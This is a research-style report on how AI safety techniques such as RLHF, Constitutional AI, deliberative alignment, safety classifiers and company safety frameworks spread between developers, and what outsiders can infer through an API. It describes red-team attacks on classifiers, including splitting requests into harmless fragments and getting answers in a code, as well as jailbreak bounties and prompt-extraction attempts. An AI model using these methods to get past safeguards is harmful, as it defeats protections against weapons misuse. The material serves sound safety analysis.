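# How AI safety techniques spread between developers by imitation, and what closed models change

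## What can be copied, and by which routes

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a larger number build models that trail them by months or years. The leading companies tend to meet each new danger first, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, so they tend to be the first to work out how to contain it. Other companies can then learn these methods by reading the leaders' papers, watching how their products behave, hiring their staff, or training on their models' outputs. Capabilities have spread in all of these ways. Whether safety methods spread as easily depends on what they consist of and how much of that outsiders can access.

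What can be copied depends largely on whether a model is closed or open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it.

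Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, is a good test case. It has two safeguards against giving users detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The first is inside the model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The second is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and flags those that enter a guarded area of biology. When it flags a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead of Fable, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

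A rival with an ordinary subscription could learn a fair amount about the classifier, because users can see each fallback to Opus 5, and they noticed many of them. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. With enough prompts, a rival could work out roughly where the boundary was, but that information would soon be out of date. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. By the company's own measurement, biology fallbacks then fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic kept the rules, the data and the experts' comments inside the company.

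The trained refusal is harder to study because the classifier diverts some questions to another model. A rival who asks Fable 5 about virology receives Opus 5's answer, which doesn't show how Fable 5 would have responded on its own.

In this report, the *leader* is the developer that has a technique or capability first, and a *follower* is one that acquires it later. A firm can lead in one technique and follow in another. A *safety technique* is any method that makes a model or its use less dangerous. *Imitation* means learning a technique from another developer's work in any way. It includes *reproduction*, which means rebuilding the technique from a description without the original code, data or weights.

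### Three layers and the traces they leave

Fable's trained refusal is a *model-level safeguard*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by a large group of experts, describes this class as "baked into the model parameters". It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers people rated highly, and adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks. Outsiders can see the effects of both by asking the model questions and noting what it declines. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is much harder to detect, because a model that never learned virology gives poor answers about it, and from outside this looks like ordinary ignorance.

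The biology classifier is a *system-level safeguard*, which runs around the model and does not depend on its weights. Anthropic can therefore detach it, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, released with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the earlier Claude Opus 4, describes other safeguards in this layer besides real-time classifiers. Slower, more accurate monitors review conversations afterwards. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic also pays a public bounty to people who report jailbreaks, and vetted customers can obtain exemptions from some of the blocking. A user would notice the classifier and could read about the bounty, but the slower monitors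 have no visible effect, so a rival learns of them only because Anthropic chose to write about them.

The third layer is company procedures, which set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, who decides on a release, and what has to be in place beforehand. Many developers describe these in a *safety framework*, a published policy that ties test results to required protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve of these frameworks in a table, from firms including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, the Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. They cover similar risks but sort them into different tiers. Under Meta's framework, for example, a model at the "high" level can't be released, and development stops at "critical".

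Procedures are the most fully documented of the things developers can copy, but there is the least evidence of how they work in practice. The same report notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited, with no standardised audits, and it cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A follower could adopt a leader's framework nearly word for word, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether anything inside the company had changed. Still, a procedure that a company does follow can lead to new techniques. Anthropic, reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, says the policy pushed it to develop its input and output classifiers. This is the company's assessment of itself, but it is plausible that the policy required a level of protection and engineers then had to find a way to provide it.

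### How techniques travel

The most useful terms for describing how techniques spread come from a study of AI capabilities, in which the researcher Ben Cottier examined the spread of models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 in late 2022. Rethink Priorities' summary of that work, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, defines *diffusion* as the spread of artifacts among different actors. An *artifact* is a product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset or a piece of code. A *diffusion mechanism* is the final means by which an actor acquires an artifact. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published it. Meta released a model as good as GPT-3, with weights that other researchers could obtain, after 23 months. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, attributes the spread before Meta's release mainly to incremental research,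 where a developer makes a modest change to a known method and trains its own model.

Cottier's scheme needs adjusting before it fits safety techniques. He concentrated on tangible artifacts and set aside tacit knowledge, such as people's judgement, which may be most of what is worth copying in a classifier that took weeks of retuning. He counted a replica as equal if it came within two percentage points of the original on the benchmarks used to test both, but safeguards have no agreed measure like this. A copied classifier might block every question on a test set and still fail against a patient attacker, or it might withstand attacks but block so many legitimate questions that the product is useless to medical students. Resemblance by itself is also weak evidence of imitation, because two actors can reach the same result independently, which Cottier called multiple discovery. Screening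 a model's output, for example, is obvious enough that two companies could each have thought of it.

Six routes matter for what follows.

The simplest route is publication. Anthropic's 2025 report outlines how to build its classifiers. A developer sorts uses into prohibited, permissible but relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible, has a model write example prompts and answers for each category, and then fine-tunes language models on the examples. Anthropic withheld the details of the threats it had prioritised, saying that publishing them might encourage attempts.

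The imaginary subscriber was observing Fable 5 through an API. In distillation, the follower collects outputs from the leader's model, the *teacher*, and trains its own model, the *student*, to produce similar ones. Because of the fallback, a rival collecting Fable 5's answers on guarded topics would get Opus 5's instead. Most closed developers also hide or encrypt the *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, which leaves the student less to learn from.

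Releasing a model's weights gives other developers the trained model itself, including any refusals it learned in training. Stolen or leaked weights would contain the same things, which is one reason leading developers spend heavily on guarding them. Staff who move between companies bring knowledge that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they did not need to reconstruct that work from the paper. Developers can also share information directly. Anthropic consulted outside biosecurity specialists on its threat models, partly at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

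### Degrees of access

There are several levels of access between a chat window and a full set of weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) quotes a six-step scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed systems through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable and fully open models. That scale describes how a developer releases a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapts a classification from software testing to AI, and this is more helpful for describing what an outsider can then learn.

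With *black-box* access, a person can send inputs and examine outputs. Chat windows and most APIs provide this, though an API also lets a rival write its own standing instructions for the model and automate thousands of questions. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *White-box* access is full access, including the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain the model. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access, which is information about how a developer built and deployed the system. A follower that reads a published safety report has a little of this, whatever its access to the model.

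*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, would get at each level of access. Even at the black-box level, an evaluator might receive a version of the model without harmlessness training, or permission to switch the classifiers off, and could then study each safeguard separately. A rival has only an ordinary customer's access to the finished product, with every safeguard running at once. The scheme also sets levels for information about safeguards. The lowest provides a list of the protections in place, the next adds filter thresholds, architecture and error rates, and the highest gives direct access to the classifiers and the datasets used to train refusals. Public documents usually include the list, some of the architecture and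 a few headline error rates.

Giving evaluators deeper access can also leak information. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and that those who review several companies might unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

Anthropic's newer classifiers show why the degree of access matters. A probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading Claude's internal activations, and anything suspicious goes on to a more powerful classifier. API customers never see those activations, so they can't recover the probe by querying the model. Having the probe would not help another developer much either, because it wouldn't work on a different model without retraining, but the developer could still copy the design.

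The table shows which layers each route could carry in principle, which is often more than it carries in practice.

| Route | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards | Company procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The training method, seldom the data | The design and some error rates | The written policy |
| Observation through an API | Which requests the model refuses, if no filter steps in first | Roughly where a filter fires | Almost nothing |
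| Distillation | Refusals that appear in the teacher's outputs | Nothing directly, though filters alter what the student learns from | Nothing |
| Released weights | The trained behaviour itself | Nothing, unless the developer releases its classifiers too | Nothing |
| Movement of staff | Know-how about training | Know-how about tuning and attacks | How decisions really get made |
| Direct sharing | Whatever the parties agree to hand over | The same | The same |

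### Knowing, building and running

A developer imitating another may know how a safeguard works but be unable to build it, or may build it but leave it switched off. People arguing about whether safety methods "spread" often don't distinguish between knowing how a safeguard works, building it, and using it.

Knowing is the cheap part wherever leaders publish. The general recipe for Anthropic's classifiers has been public since early 2025, and a competent engineer could explain it after an afternoon's reading. (Leaders do not publish everything, and critics call it *safety hoarding* when a company withholds useful safety research for commercial advantage.)

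Building a classifier takes more than knowing its design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the newer version, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, none drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A follower that copies the design without comparable testing will not know how good its copy is. For capabilities, the obstacle Cottier found was computing power. He estimated that it made up about 87 percent of the combined computing and salary cost of developing a GPT-3-like model, so a follower without enough chips could not build one. For a classifier, the scarce inputs appear to be skilled attackers, biosecurity expertise and time for retuning, though nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown.

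Whether to run a finished safeguard is a business decision as well as a technical one. According to Anthropic, the first version of its classifiers added about 23 percent to computing costs, which its researchers considered an obstacle to deployment. The company says the newer version adds about 1 percent and refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. A classifier can still irritate customers, as it did Fable's biology users, and a company may decide to exempt some of them, as Anthropic does with vetted organisations.

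A developer that downloads someone else's moderation model runs a safeguard it did not build and may not understand. A developer that distils from a cautious teacher model may end up with a model that refuses some requests, even though no one at the company decided that it should.

A follower can therefore acquire a capability by one route and the matching safeguards later by another, or never. The *safeguard lag* is the number of months between a follower's reaching a dangerous capability and its having safeguards to match. The safeguard date is harder to establish than the capability date. A benchmark score can show roughly when a model became capable, but a published framework or an announced classifier only shows when a company said it was ready.

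## Copying safety methods and policies from what leaders publish

Reading a paper is the easiest way to learn a safety technique, since it requires no access to the leader's model, staff or weights. Four techniques from OpenAI and Anthropic have spread this way. Outsiders have tried to rebuild each one from the published method, but had to find substitutes for whatever the leader had not released, such as the training data, the safety policy or the model that wrote the examples.

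### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, using it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to language models, and its March 2022 description of a model called InstructGPT became the standard account of the method.

The recipe starts with a pretrained language model and a set of prompts. Paid workers write good answers to the prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. Workers then rank several of the model's own answers to a prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) is close to the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Finally, reinforcement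 learning adjusts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. If the workers preferred refusals to dangerous requests, the finished model tends to refuse them too.

Anthropic described its own version of RLHF in April 2022, one month after InstructGPT, but some of its founders had come from OpenAI and probably didn't need the paper. Meta is a better example of a follower. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published a long account of its RLHF training, for which its contractors had made more than a million comparisons of model responses. OpenAI had published the procedure but not InstructGPT's comparisons, and Meta had the money to buy new ones.

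In 2024, Shengyi Huang and colleagues more closely reproduced a 2020 OpenAI project that had used RLHF to improve summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI had released the human comparisons from that project, so they only had to replace the language model, and they used an open family called Pythia. Even with the data, they listed more than 20 implementation details that a working version had to get right. Their two larger models beat the one OpenAI released. The project measured the quality of summaries, so it provides little evidence about safety, but it suggests how much a reader of a well-documented method still has to work out.

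RLHF is now an ordinary part of training. The newer methods keep most of its machinery and change who, or what, supplies the judgements.

### Constitutional AI

Having people read and rank harmful answers is slow, expensive and unpleasant. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that uses a model to do much of that work, guided by a written list of principles called the constitution.

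The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the human rankings of harmfulness, and training continues much as in RLHF. The developer needs the principles, a supply of prompts, and a model good enough to criticise its own answers.

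The last of these can be a problem for a follower with a small model. Anthropic's original had about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the same workflow on Llama 3-8B, an open-weight Meta model with about 8 billion. The final stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Attacks on the finished model succeeded 40.8 percent less often, and its helpfulness score fell by 9.8 percent. Anthropic had found a similar trade-off. But Zhang also saw clear signs of model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output gets worse, and suggested that a small model's revisions may simply be too poor to learn from. That is a result from one small model, so it can't establish how large a model has to be. (Zhang's was not the first attempt, either. Researchers at Hugging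 Face, which hosts open models, had published an open version in February 2024.)

It is harder to tell whether other leading developers use Constitutional AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of Llama 3, cites Anthropic's paper, so Meta's researchers knew of the method, but the citation doesn't establish that they trained a model with it.

Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long document. The 2026 revision has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Other researchers can train on material derived from it, as *Constitutional adapters* (2026) did. Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored stories and answers that reflect the constitution. The paper also used a control set built from an invented handbook on careful work, which has a similar structure and tone but contains no ethics and no mention of AI. Comparing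 the two separated the effect of Anthropic's values from the effect of training on a lot of prose in that style. The constitution was free, but the researchers relied on Anthropic's model to turn it into training data.

### Deliberative alignment

With RLHF and Constitutional AI, a model has to infer its developer's rules from answers that follow them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, instead trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

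Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, rebuilt the method at the University of Maryland and set out its steps. The developer starts with harmless and harmful prompts, labelled by category, such as harassment or self-harm. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the policy for its category, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the policy text, and a reward model filters out the bad examples. Fine-tuning on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers produces a model that can apply the policy without being shown it. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning.

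For this to work, the developer has to remove the policy from the training examples. It could instead paste the whole policy into every conversation, but that would be slow, and the model might overlook the relevant passage.

Pathmanathan and Huang had to replace nearly every ingredient. Their prompts came from a public collection, STAR-41K, and open reasoning models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote the traces. OpenAI's version can train the same model that wrote the traces, but Pathmanathan and Huang trained weaker student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that did not reason before training. The choice of teacher considerably affects a student's safety, as a later section discusses. For the reward model they used Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, which also judged the finished models. Using it for both saved money but weakens the evidence, because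 a student could learn to match Llama Guard's particular judgments, including its mistakes.

The student models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often to prompts they could also answer safely. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that many prompts a student had failed on the first try got safe answers more than half the time.

They traced the unsafe answers to the model as it was before safety training. For each answer, they computed the cosine similarity, h₁·h₀ / (‖h₁‖‖h₀‖), between the last token's internal representation in the trained student, h₁, and in the original model, h₀. This is near 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to score higher, which suggests that the training had changed the student less in those cases. Picking the least similar of the eight answers cut the success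 of attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks. They call the loss of general ability minimal, but they report average losses of 7.6 percent on a maths test and 11.4 percent on a general-knowledge test.

None of this shows whether OpenAI's own models retain unsafe behavior in the same way, since they are much larger and were trained on different data. For a developer copying the method with a small open model, it seems to work partially, and the unsafe behavior that remains depends on the starting model.

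### Constitutional classifiers

The fourth technique adds a filter without changing the main model. Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025, with a constitution that describes what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications.

Anthropic starts with a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, and has it write requests in every category of the constitution, along with answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and has a model generate new attacks. It adds ordinary requests from contractors so that the classifiers learn to recognize harmless ones. Finally, it fine-tunes two language models on this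 data, one to judge the user's requests and the other to judge the main model's replies.

The output classifier has the harder task because users see an answer as the model writes it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. In training, Anthropic penalises the difference between each estimate and the label of the whole answer, and sums the penalties over all positions.

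Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the company's estimate, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. In automated tests, a later version refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, against 14 percent for the model alone, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. These are all Anthropic's own figures, and the company left some details of the method out of the paper for security.

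### Two reproductions of the classifiers

Astroware AI, a small American company, released an open-weight version called HaloGuard in July 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists what the company took from Anthropic: a written constitution, training examples generated from it, and harmless examples treated as seriously as harmful ones. The company claims HaloGuard is the first open-weight implementation of the idea.

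Much of the rest is new. Astroware wrote its own constitution, which covers fraud, self-harm, copyright and many other subjects besides weapons, and divided it into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory is paired with a harmless one that has similar vocabulary. Arson, for instance, might be paired with questions about how investigators detect accelerants. Without these pairs, a classifier can score well by treating certain words as dangerous, and then it blocks students, journalists and fire investigators who use them. Astroware fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, whereas Anthropic had started from versions of Claude. Astroware also had to set its own threshold for each label.

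Astroware wanted harmful prompts in 46 languages besides English and used models from other developers, including OpenAI and xAI, to translate them. Because these models had their own safety training, they typically refused between 5 and 20 percent of the harmful prompts in a language. One refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English phrases, and Astroware found it labelled as harmless. The company then built a detector that recognises refusals by meaning. Anthropic could largely avoid this problem because it has a helpful-only model in house.

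Computing power was no obstacle. Training took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 for the larger, on two Nvidia H100 chips.

On seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard had an average F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best rival open classifier in the comparison. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that were harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flagged, and 100 is perfect. The smaller model missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. The larger model had a slightly higher F1 score, but Astroware reports its false alarm rate as 3.5 percent in the summary and 4.7 percent in the results. After checking the apparent misses against its own constitution, the company argues that most of them are errors in the tests' labels.

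I don't think these scores show that HaloGuard matches the original, because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic paid people to keep attacking until they got through, and counted false alarms on ordinary customer traffic. Astroware mostly used fixed sets of labelled prompts, many of them deliberately borderline.

HaloGuard also copies only half of a design that Anthropic had already changed. It checks users' questions but not the model's replies, though Astroware plans to add output checks later. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported in January 2026 that attackers could get past the input classifier by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in a code that only made sense alongside the question. Anthropic replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and answer together,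 and testers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query. Astroware published its design six months after that paper. A developer that relies on published papers can easily be a generation behind, particularly when the leader learns about a weakness from its own testers.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's filter for requests to help with cyberattacks. DeepMind adopted a lower-compute component from Anthropic's 2025 post *Cost-effective constitutional classifiers via representation re-use*, a probe that reads a model's internal activations. A probe has to be trained for each model, so DeepMind copied the design and trained its own probes on Gemini.

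Anthropic's researchers had smoothed the probe's scores with a running average, s_j = α·f_j + (1 − α)·s_(j−1), where f_j is the raw score at token j, and flagged the prompt according to the highest value of s. Kramár and colleagues copied this method, including Anthropic's value of α = 0.5, and tested it against alternatives. They wanted a method that could handle very long prompts, where a short dangerous passage can disappear in an average over thousands of harmless tokens. One of their new designs has several detectors that each pick out the highest-scoring token, and adds up the results.

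Their best probes performed about as well as asking a full Gemini model to judge each request, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Passing the probe's uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash improved results further, though with wide error bars. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google's work is the best-documented case of one leading developer building on another's published safeguard and deploying the result. Interest in the technique has continued, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026) cites both the 2025 post and the newer classifier paper.

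### How long the copying took

The lags below count calendar months from the leader's publication to the follower's.

| Technique | First published | Later use or reproduction | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | OpenAI, March 2022 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 16 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Hugging Face, February 2024 | 14 |
| | | Zhang, April 2025 | 28 |
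| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, December 2024 | Pathmanathan and Huang, April 2026 | 16 |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic, January 2025 | Kramár and colleagues, January 2026 | 12 |
| | | *HaloGuard 1.0*, July 2026 | 18 |

These figures are closer to upper limits than to measurements of difficulty. Pathmanathan and Huang cite three other groups that adapted deliberative alignment in 2025, so the first outside versions arrived within about a year. Companies have little reason to announce that they have copied something, and may have used it for months before writing about it. Academics have to wait for a suitable open model. A university group could not have copied deliberative alignment cheaply before open reasoning models existed, and DeepSeek released the first prominent one only in January 2025.

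### The spread of safety frameworks

Company policies are easier to copy than any of these techniques, since a follower needs no data or chips to write one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

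Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish frameworks of their own by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, up from three less than a year earlier. It still counted twelve in December, in the latest edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

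01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI are the three Chinese developers among the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes all three among the companies that had signed but not yet published a framework, along with Mistral AI of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung had published something that METR did not count as a full framework. That leaves twelve signatories, the same number as the frameworks METR counted. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI did publish a risk management framework that sets thresholds for severe risks, though it is not one of METR's twelve.

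METR compared the twelve texts on nine elements. Its results are easier to interpret with the missing companies written in.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
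| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The elements that appear in every framework, such as promises of accountability and future updates, commit a company to the least. A promise to stop developing a model could cost a great deal of money, and a third of the companies left it out. The rarest element is a technical commitment to draw out a model's full ability during testing. Without it, a company can easily stay under its own thresholds, because a weak test makes a model look safe.

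Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) include all nine elements in their frameworks, while Cohere includes four. So some followers adopted the first three companies' whole structure, while others took a few parts and wrote about different risks. Cohere and NVIDIA devote much of their frameworks to the risks of particular uses, and xAI and Magic rely more than most on benchmark scores.

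Published policies also go out of date. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. A developer that adopted the 2025 text would now have a policy that Anthropic no longer uses.

### Whether practice follows the text

METR's table records what companies wrote down, so finding out what they did requires outside testers, or at least a critical reader of their results. OpenAI's July 2025 release of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, had both. OpenAI treated the product as having reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk in its framework, which required safeguards to be in place before release.

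The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards over four rounds and found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI says it patched. The institute had access to OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring model. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It also warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model as it reasons and uses tools, so a failure in that monitoring could defeat the other safeguards. This evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the testers and published the account, but the framework did lead to real work in this case.

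The evidence is less favourable for dangerous-capability testing. OpenAI's framework is one of the seven that include a promise to draw out a model's full capability, but the company's report on ChatGPT agent says that its cyber results are probably lower bounds and that better methods could raise them substantially. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, calls this part of the testing dubious and says OpenAI never makes clear which results would worry it. It also says that OpenAI tested earlier models for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, but apparently not this one.

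So a company whose written policy includes all nine elements can still carry out some of them thoroughly and others in ways that critics dispute. One product from one company can't show how far policy and practice differ across the industry. We would need test results like those for ChatGPT agent to show that G42, for example, has adopted Anthropic's practices as well as its kind of document.

### Telling imitation from common causes

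Similar safeguards can also appear without anyone copying. OpenAI's biology monitor for ChatGPT agent looks a lot like Anthropic's. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96 percent of biology-related content, and the second caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a reasoning monitor that OpenAI had already been running on o3 and o4-mini since their release in April 2025. That release came three months after Anthropic's first classifier paper.

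The dates don't strongly support the conclusion that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because three months is a short time to read a paper and then build, test and deploy a system. Anthropic's January 2025 paper also had no two-stage design. Anthropic's researchers did study one in a 2025 post on classifiers that use less compute, but OpenAI described its own in the same year, so this feature doesn't show that either company copied the other. More likely, neither needed to copy. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades, in which a classifier that uses little compute runs before one that uses more, back to work from 2001, long before language models. Both companies had also reached the point where their own policies required stronger protection against biological misuse, and a cascade is an obvious way to provide it. OpenAI's reference list contains no Anthropic paper, but this is only weak evidence against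 copying, because companies don't have to cite what they learn from.

In their work on probes, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind cite Anthropic's work, describe its method and use its setting of 0.5 in their comparison. A team working independently might well have thought of smoothing a probe's scores, but it would have had less reason to choose the same number. Arbitrary details like this are better evidence of copying than sensible choices, which anybody might make, and historians of texts use copied mistakes in the same way.

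Safety frameworks contain few arbitrary details that would reveal copying. Their biological thresholds are very similar. Anthropic's covers help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's covers help for novices with a basic relevant background, and G42's covers help for someone with only introductory biology. These companies may have read one another's policies, or they may equally have consulted the same small community of biosecurity experts and been told that the main danger was a model that let amateurs do what only specialists could before.

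Developers also share an adviser, METR, which has written example frameworks, including one for companies not yet at the frontier, and offers to help developers considering a policy. Two companies that started from the same draft would produce similar policies even if neither had read the other's.

The timing suggests that companies published these frameworks largely because of the Seoul commitments. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after companies had promised to publish them, most of the other signatories never published one, and the count stopped rising after the deadline. If followers had mainly been learning from the leaders' example, I would expect a more gradual increase, with some frameworks from companies that had made no such promise.

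METR had already counted twelve safety frameworks by the time the European Union published its code of practice in July 2025, so regulation came too late to explain them. The code asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53, signed that September, obliges large developers to publish and follow a framework. Both will make it harder to tell whether later versions are similar because of imitation, since companies that revise their thresholds to satisfy the EU will become more alike.

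Imitation and common causes can also overlap. The Seoul commitments asked companies for thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping, all of which Anthropic had put in its policy eight months earlier. The people who drafted the commitments very probably consulted that policy and OpenAI's. A company that then wrote a framework to meet its Seoul commitments may therefore have adopted Anthropic's structure without reading Anthropic's policy.

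## What outsiders can infer about safeguards through an API

Papers and policies contain only what a leader chose to publish. A follower that wants to know more can open an account, send the leader's model thousands of requests and study the answers. It learns less this way than an official evaluator would, because it meets every safeguard at once and may face limits on how many requests it can send. Charnock and colleagues say such limits can keep test results from being statistically significant.

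### What a customer can and can't see

Refusals are the easiest thing to study. A follower can ask about medication doses or lock-picking in many wordings and record which requests the model declines, whether it gives a reason, and whether it offers an alternative. Giving the same prompts to different companies' models also shows how they differ. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes doing this with ChatGPT and Claude. One difference was that ChatGPT would make fun of a short, balding computer science professor. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, allows this, so an outsider could trace the behaviour to a written rule.

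A follower can repeat its tests on each new version and see what has changed, though often not why. Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to end a conversation with an abusive user. Users can see the conversation close, but they know the reason only because Anthropic explained it. Before release, Opus 4 had shown apparent signs of distress in abusive exchanges, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French press report. Claude can use the feature in Anthropic's own chat and coding products, so a rival testing only through the API might never see it.

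Some of the written instructions are public. Anthropic published the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, the text that comes before every conversation. OpenAI keeps a changelog for its Model Spec, and Anima, a group that writes about AI welfare, runs an archive that compares successive versions of Claude's constitution. People also try to make models reveal instructions that developers meant to keep private, with mixed results.

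Outsiders can't inspect a model's training data through an API. If a model refuses every question on a public safety test, they can't tell from its answers alone whether it learned a general rule or its developer trained it on that test.

No number of queries can reveal a classifier's threshold to a follower. Suppose the classifier gives each request x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the request if s(x) > t. The follower sees only whether the request got through. If the developer squared every score and squared t as well, the system would block exactly the same requests, so the follower couldn't tell which threshold was in use. The follower can learn which of its own requests are blocked, but a different classifier could match all of those results and differ on the next request.

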